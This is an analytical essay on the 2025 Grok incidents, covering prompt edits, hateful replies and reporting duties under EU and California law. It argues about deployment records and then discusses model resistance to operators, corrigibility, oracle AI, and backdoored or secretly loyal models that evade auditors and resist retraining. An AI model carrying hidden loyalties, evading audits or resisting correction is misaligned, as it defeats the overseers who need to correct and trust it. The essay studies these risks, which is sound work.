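The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, just after the two incidents, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies must report serious incidents involving these models to the Commission's AI Office. The definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

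Only that last category could plausibly fit the July replies. The Commission could argue that a bot which recommends rounding up Jews has led to such a breach. xAI could reply that offensive text alone doesn't breach any specific obligation, and no court has settled the point. A prompt edit is reportable only if its results fall into one of these categories, so an employee could slant Grok's answers about South Africa for a year without triggering a report. The overlap between the two EU laws adds more doubt. Yaşar explains that the AI Act may presume a company has met its duties on systemic risk if the model is built into a platform that the DSA already covers.

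The DSA does not generally require platforms to report chatbot failures. X must assess risks every year, and again before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Launching the reply bot might have required an assessment, but changing a few lines of its prompt probably would not, and an employee evading review would not file one first. The one narrow reporting duty is that a platform must tell the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety. Instructions for breaking into a named person's house, like those Grok gave about a lawyer in July, might meet that test if the target lived in the EU.

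California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include unauthorised modifications of a model's weights that result in death or injury. The May edit doesn't meet this definition, because it changed the prompt and injured nobody. The other kinds of incident involve catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The distinction xAI drew in 2025 between the prompt and the model therefore now matters legally in the state where it worked on Grok. The law's whistleblower protections also centre on catastrophic risks, so an engineer who objected to a slanted political instruction would probably have to rely on other laws.

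Musk and representatives of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all three. It creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

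On 3 December the companies, including xAI's parent SpaceX, agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

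The internal team partly repeats a promise xAI made in May 2025 to have people watching Grok's answers around the clock. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. Keeping even one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time staff. The monitors may have been a separate group, but otherwise xAI could not have kept its promise.

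An auditor could make a difference if the job is defined broadly enough. The Accord covers the "alignment" of models in deployment as well as in training, so an auditor might reasonably ask who can edit the reply bot's prompt, and compare the live text with the approved one. But the risks the Accord names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they shouldn't, and an auditor could examine all of those without looking at the prompt of a bot on X. If the auditor did find an unauthorised edit, they would report it to the board's committee, and nothing in the Accord would oblige SpaceX to tell the public. The committee's independence from Musk would then matter a great deal, since he runs the company and may have wanted the edit himself. The White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January.

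## What the incidents show about the safety record of AI assistants

One common reason for thinking that AI assistants are fairly safe is their deployment record, the history of what they have done in public use. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI assistants have served more than a billion people.
2. Serious harm has been rare in proportion to that use.
3. Systems that only answer questions are therefore fairly safe.
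4. More capable systems that only answer questions will probably be fairly safe too.

The Grok incidents don't affect the first premise and barely affect the second. Even a few thousand hateful replies would be a tiny share of what assistants write. People can dispute how rare serious harm has been, since that depends on what they count and how much of it is reported, but the Grok incidents don't resolve that dispute.

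The incidents weaken the step from the second line to the third. Good behaviour under one set of instructions is evidence of how a model behaves under those instructions and similar ones. Nearly all of the recorded conversations took place under prompts that a company had written for ordinary customers. They are weak evidence of what the same models do when someone at the company adds a paragraph about South Africa, or when an update restores eleven forgotten lines. The failures in May and July 2025 came from changes on the operator's side, and another million good answers under the old prompt would not have made them less likely.

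The safety record also provides some evidence about operators. Several companies have run assistants for years and, as Platformer observed, they keep changing their prompts, yet most of the changes have caused no scandal. But the sample of prompt changes is much smaller than a billion users would suggest. If a company holds 100 million conversations under one prompt, each conversation tests the model, but together they test the company's process for changing prompts only once.

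### Independent and shared failures

Suppose two assistants each handle a million conversations a day and give one bad answer a day on average. The first has an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving a bad answer in each conversation. The second normally gives no bad answers, but each day there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the company makes a faulty change, which spoils one answer in 1,000 that day, or about 1,000 answers in total.

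The chance that the first assistant gets through 100 days without a bad answer is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁸) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

and the chance for the second is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

| | Independent errors | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad answers a day | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answers on an ordinary day | Usually 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Bad answers on a very bad day, about one in 1,000 | 5 or 6 | About 1,000 |
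| Chance of 100 spotless days | Practically zero | About 90% |

A record of 100 days without an incident would rule out the first kind of risk at this rate, but it provides almost no evidence about the second. An observer who initially thinks a company is equally likely to have or lack the second assistant's weakness should, after 100 clean days, still put the chance of the weakness at 0.905/1.905, or about 47%.

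Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 daily risk of an incident with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years, whether the assistant handles a million conversations a day or 100 million. The larger assistant would produce 100,000 bad answers on a faulty day instead of 1,000, but that would still count as one faulty day. Combining the records of ten companies would cut the time to about 300 days, but only if all ten had the same risk, and a careful company's record is weak evidence of a careless company's risk.

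xAI's own rate was evidently far worse than 1 in 1,000. Three faulty changes to Grok became public between mid-February and early July 2025, or about one every 50 days. Even at that rate, a company would get through the 54 days between the May edit and the July update without another fault about a third of the time. (Three events are too few for a reliable estimate, and the count leaves out any change that nobody noticed.)

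The example also assumes that people notice every faulty day. If they noticed only one in five, the second assistant would have about a 98% chance of appearing fault-free for 100 days.

Real assistants have both shared failures and scattered errors. Engineers can end a shared failure by undoing a single change, whereas scattered errors may have no common cause to remove. But a shared failure can also do damage that scattered errors can't. Giving a thousand people the same false claim the day before an election is worse than giving a thousand people unrelated mistakes over three years.

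### Whether this was alignment succeeding

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it. James Medlock, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, joked that the July replies looked like "a case of succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts". If he was right, the technology worked and the fault lay with the owner, because the model did what he wanted.

Platformer concluded that whatever values a model may have picked up from its training data, models "ultimately" express "what their creators tell them to". This fits the May incident better than the July one, because in May someone told Grok to bring up "white genocide" and it did. But the conclusion is a little too strong even for May, when Grok mostly hedged about the claim itself.

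In July, Grok's posts went well past anything Musk had publicly asked for. Goedecke thought Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing, "just not quite that right-wing". He allowed that Musk's own views might be more extreme than Grok's, but took the deletions and the apology as signs that somebody had made a mistake. This is only moderate evidence, since a company might delete posts it secretly liked once they became embarrassing. Musk's complaint that he couldn't find a setting between "woke" and "mechahitler" is stronger evidence, because he was saying he couldn't get what he wanted.

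An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a reason why such attempts go wrong, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. He said that it is hard to make a model trained on human ratings even "centrist", and that a model simply told to hold other views becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". He thought that changing its views properly would take thousands of tasteful example answers to touchy questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, was struck that a company could do this by accident. He wrote that if someone had predicted it in 2005, he would have accused them of exaggerating their pessimism.

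But if Medlock was right, an assistant is as safe as the intentions of whoever controls its instructions, and its good record mostly reflects that operators have wanted good behaviour. That would weaken the argument from the record more than an accident would. According to xAI, the person who edited the prompt in May had no authority to do so. Grok followed the edited prompt anyway, because a model can't tell from the text of a system prompt who wrote it.

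### Harm in words, in public, for less than a day

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, saw some good news in the "MechaHitler" episode because it happened in public, where anyone could search for the replies and see them. He called Grok "in some ways the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet". Users discovered both faults quickly, and each incident was over within a day. Nobody is known to have been physically harmed, though Will Stancil had good reason to worry.

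Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* also doubted that the replies would turn anyone into a Nazi. Its concern was that conspiracy theories start to seem reasonable when they come from a system that many people treat as an authority. Nobody seems to have measured whether these replies had that effect. It is plausible, because Renault and colleagues found that a chatbot's fact-check could shift beliefs. However, a reply in which a bot calls itself MechaHitler probably has less authority than a sober verdict on a news story.

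These crude failures may have done some good by warning people that a chatbot's owner can control what it says. Platformer quotes Max Read's argument that people might find an AI that "works like magic" eerily persuasive, but should treat one that its owner visibly controls with the suspicion they give a newspaper. A commenter on the Techdirt article was less hopeful, pointing out that people trusted Grok even though they had other chatbots to choose from, including ones they could run themselves.

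xAI corrected Grok quickly only because the bot posted in public and the changes to it were crude. Most assistants answer in private, and Platformer expected later interventions to become subtler and more personalised. If an operator slants each user's answers differently, two users who compare them may assume the difference came from how they phrased their questions.

The harm consisted only of words, but this is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an assistant that only answers questions can do harm only through its answers and what people do after reading them. If harm in words never counted as serious, the third line of the argument would be true by definition and need no record to support it.

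### Whether xAI is a special case

xAI was unusually careless, so its failures might say little about other companies. This is partly right. Neither OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o nor Google's diverse Nazi soldiers came close to recommending Hitler. A sensible estimate of the risk at a typical company would be well below one faulty change every 50 days.

But those two cases resemble Grok's. In Goedecke's account, each company pushed its model in a direction it wanted, and the model went too far. OpenAI wanted users to feel good, and Google wanted to avoid racial bias in its images. He expects more of these mistakes as companies try to instil particular beliefs, and predicts that advertising will eventually produce a model that brings up a product in "increasingly unhinged contexts".

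Other companies' assistants can also be changed the way somebody changed Grok in May, by editing the system prompt. Platformer describes Drew Breunig's review of the 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude. Breunig found many "hotfixes", text that Anthropic had added to correct problems after release. One told Claude that Trump was president, because its training data ended in October 2024, before he won the election. This edit was true and useful, but it reached everyone whose conversations used that prompt, and most of them presumably never knew about it.

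Techdirt argued that the problem is any single party, whether a person, a company or a government, controlling a system that millions rely on, so replacing Musk would not solve it. It proposed that users choose their own values, sources and filters. In the example of the two invented assistants, this would break up one large shared failure into many small ones. The same reader objected that users would then bring their own biases. Many users would presumably also keep the default settings, so the company's choice would still affect all of them at once.

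### Whether a model should resist its operator

If the danger comes through the operator, a model that can refuse the operator's instructions seems an obvious remedy. The science writer Clay Farris Naff suggested a version of this in a 2014 comment on *Superintelligence 15*, a guide Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group. The group was discussing *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Naff worried that a narcissistic and aggressive leader might end up in charge of such a system, and he thought this was a reason to give the AI some autonomy, for example "the ability to refuse a genocidal command".

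A model could resist mildly by telling users that it had received an odd instruction, as Grok did in a few of its May replies, or more firmly by declining to follow the instruction. At the strongest, it could try to stop its operator from editing, retraining or switching it off. Researchers call a model corrigible if it accepts that kind of correction. The first two kinds of resistance are compatible with corrigibility, because a model can refuse to assert a falsehood and still let engineers change it.

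But refusals can also block legitimate prompt edits, which are the majority. Suppose a company makes 1,000 edits a year, two of them abusive, and its model refuses 90% of the abusive edits and 1% of the others. It would block about two abusive edits and ten legitimate ones, so about five in six of its refusals would be mistakes. Some of those mistakes could be serious. In July 2025 xAI used the prompt to stop Grok 4 from adopting Musk's opinions, and a model trained to resist its operator's political instructions might have rejected that fix.

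Disclosure is less risky, because a false alarm does the company little harm beyond some embarrassment or a leaked line of its prompt. Since models also invent instructions, a disclosure would be a reason to check the logs but wouldn't prove that the instruction existed.

Resisting correction is much more dangerous, because a model that protects its values from its operator also protects its faults. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) points out that an attacker who plants a hidden aim in a model partway through training must also make the model resist later training, or the company may erase the aim without knowing it was there. The post asks whether defenders could use the same method to train a model to resist only the planting of such aims, and leaves the question open. It is hard to see how a model would reliably distinguish an attack from a repair when both arrive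 as training.

On balance, the better model seems to be one that refuses to present clear falsehoods as fact, whoever asks, and never interferes with correction. Such a model would have handled the May instruction better than Grok did. It would have had less to object to in July, because none of the revived lines called for anything false or hateful. Grok then needed the ordinary ability to refuse to write praise of Hitler, even when instructed to match the tone of a thread.

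### Confining an AI to answering questions

Some proposals for controlling a very capable AI would deliberately limit it to answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed such a system, which they called an Oracle AI. They were worried about a superintelligent system with flawed goals of its own, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

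Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book, where he compared oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for another, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-term aims without waiting. As Grace summarises the chapter, people might misuse even an oracle that works as intended, and the apparent order of safety, with oracles first, becomes less obvious once one considers how far each design depends on a single human.

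Grok's reply bot is a far weaker system, but on X it did little besides answer people who tagged it. It stayed within those limits throughout both incidents, without breaking into anything or acting on its own. It still told people interested in baseball about "white genocide", which shows that limiting what a system can do doesn't control who instructs it.

Supporters of confinement mainly want it as a protection from an AI's own bad goals, and the incidents are no evidence against it for that purpose. The July failure is also not very relevant to a confined superintelligent oracle, because a laboratory would be unlikely to connect one to a public thread full of trolls. The May failure is much more relevant, because it needed only one person with access to the instructions and no hostile crowd.

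A more capable oracle would make such an edit harder to detect. Anyone could check Grok's claims about South Africa against court rulings and police figures. But people would ask a superhuman oracle questions they couldn't answer themselves, so they would often have nothing to compare its answers with. Grace describes a similar difficulty with a genie that previews its plans. The genie has to summarise heavily, so its preview may omit the detail that makes a plan disastrous. An operator who had slanted the answers could slant the summaries too. A small group of expert users might read each answer more carefully than people on X read Grok's, but there would be far fewer of them to notice a change.

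The guide also reproduces an old argument by Yudkowsky that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, needs goals. To answer a question, a capable AI has to decide how to look for knowledge and which of many possible answers to select. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a small example. Limiting a system to answering questions does not control how it picks its sources.

Human oversight is the usual remedy, but Grace points out that it can be slow and expensive. If people had to understand every decision a powerful AI made, the AI might lose out to unsupervised rivals. Supervising an AI's instructions is much cheaper than supervising its answers, because there are far fewer instructions.

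One reader in Grace's group suggested requiring several people to approve an edit together, as with launching nuclear weapons, and then asked how anyone could know that they were all honest. If two reviewers each had a 10% chance of approving a bad edit and judged independently, both would approve it only 1% of the time. But if the company's owner wants the edit, their decisions are no longer independent, and the second reviewer may add almost no protection.

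### Hidden loyalties

The instruction in Grok's prompt in May was easy to notice, and users got the model to describe it. An operator who wanted to influence people for years would do better to train the aim into the model's weights, where there is no text to read. In a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson and colleagues warned that company leaders might build systems secretly loyal to them.

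*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) describes a model as having a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, the "principal", and has not disclosed this to the people who use, run or audit it. Some loyalties appear only after a trigger such as a password, while others could affect any conversation in which the principal has something to gain. The model's response can range from one fixed action to whatever the model selects as most useful to the principal.

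None of the known Grok cases clearly meets the definition of a secret loyalty. The May instruction promoted a claim, but no particular actor is known to have had an interest in it. The February line protected two named men, but users could extract the prompt that contained it. The agenda cites Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's views as an illustration of what a secret loyalty might look like. xAI said the habit was unintended and came from the model's information about who had made it. If so, the behaviour resembles a loyalty but lacks the intention that the definition requires. Outsiders who saw only Grok's answers could not have told whether the behaviour was intended.

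*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones. If a company states in its published documents that its model will favour someone, the public can object and customers can leave. People who plant secret loyalties design them to escape this scrutiny. Publishing system prompts, as xAI has done since May 2025, therefore helps mostly with operators willing to be open.

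Researchers have already built simple versions. In an experiment described in the agenda, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under narrow conditions. Auditors with realistic access, meaning they could only question the models, could not tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. Such a model could build up an excellent deployment record because it would behave normally until the right conditions arose.

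The person responsible does not have to work for the company. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The "or" is useful because it makes the definition cover a secret change that the company's owner has approved as well as one that an employee makes without permission.

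Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. That is probably right for a strong bias trained into a model before release. The argument is weaker for edits an operator makes after release, especially if they shift the answers slowly.

More hopefully, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a hidden loyalty in one company's model probably won't appear in another's, because the same person would have to get into both companies. Models from different companies can therefore check each other's work. With the invented numbers used earlier, two companies would have a faulty day on the same date only once in a million days. Ordinary misalignment may be different, because a problem that one company's training methods can't fix may appear in every company's models.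 The check also fails if one company gets so far ahead that no rival's model can judge its model's answers, which is more likely than not, according to the post.

Testers would also know which people to ask about first. The post estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of powerful states and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 counting every insider with the right access. A tester can ask a model about each of them in situations where that person has something to gain, and compare the answers with those about similar people. At xAI, the tester would start with Musk and would need to be someone he couldn't dismiss.
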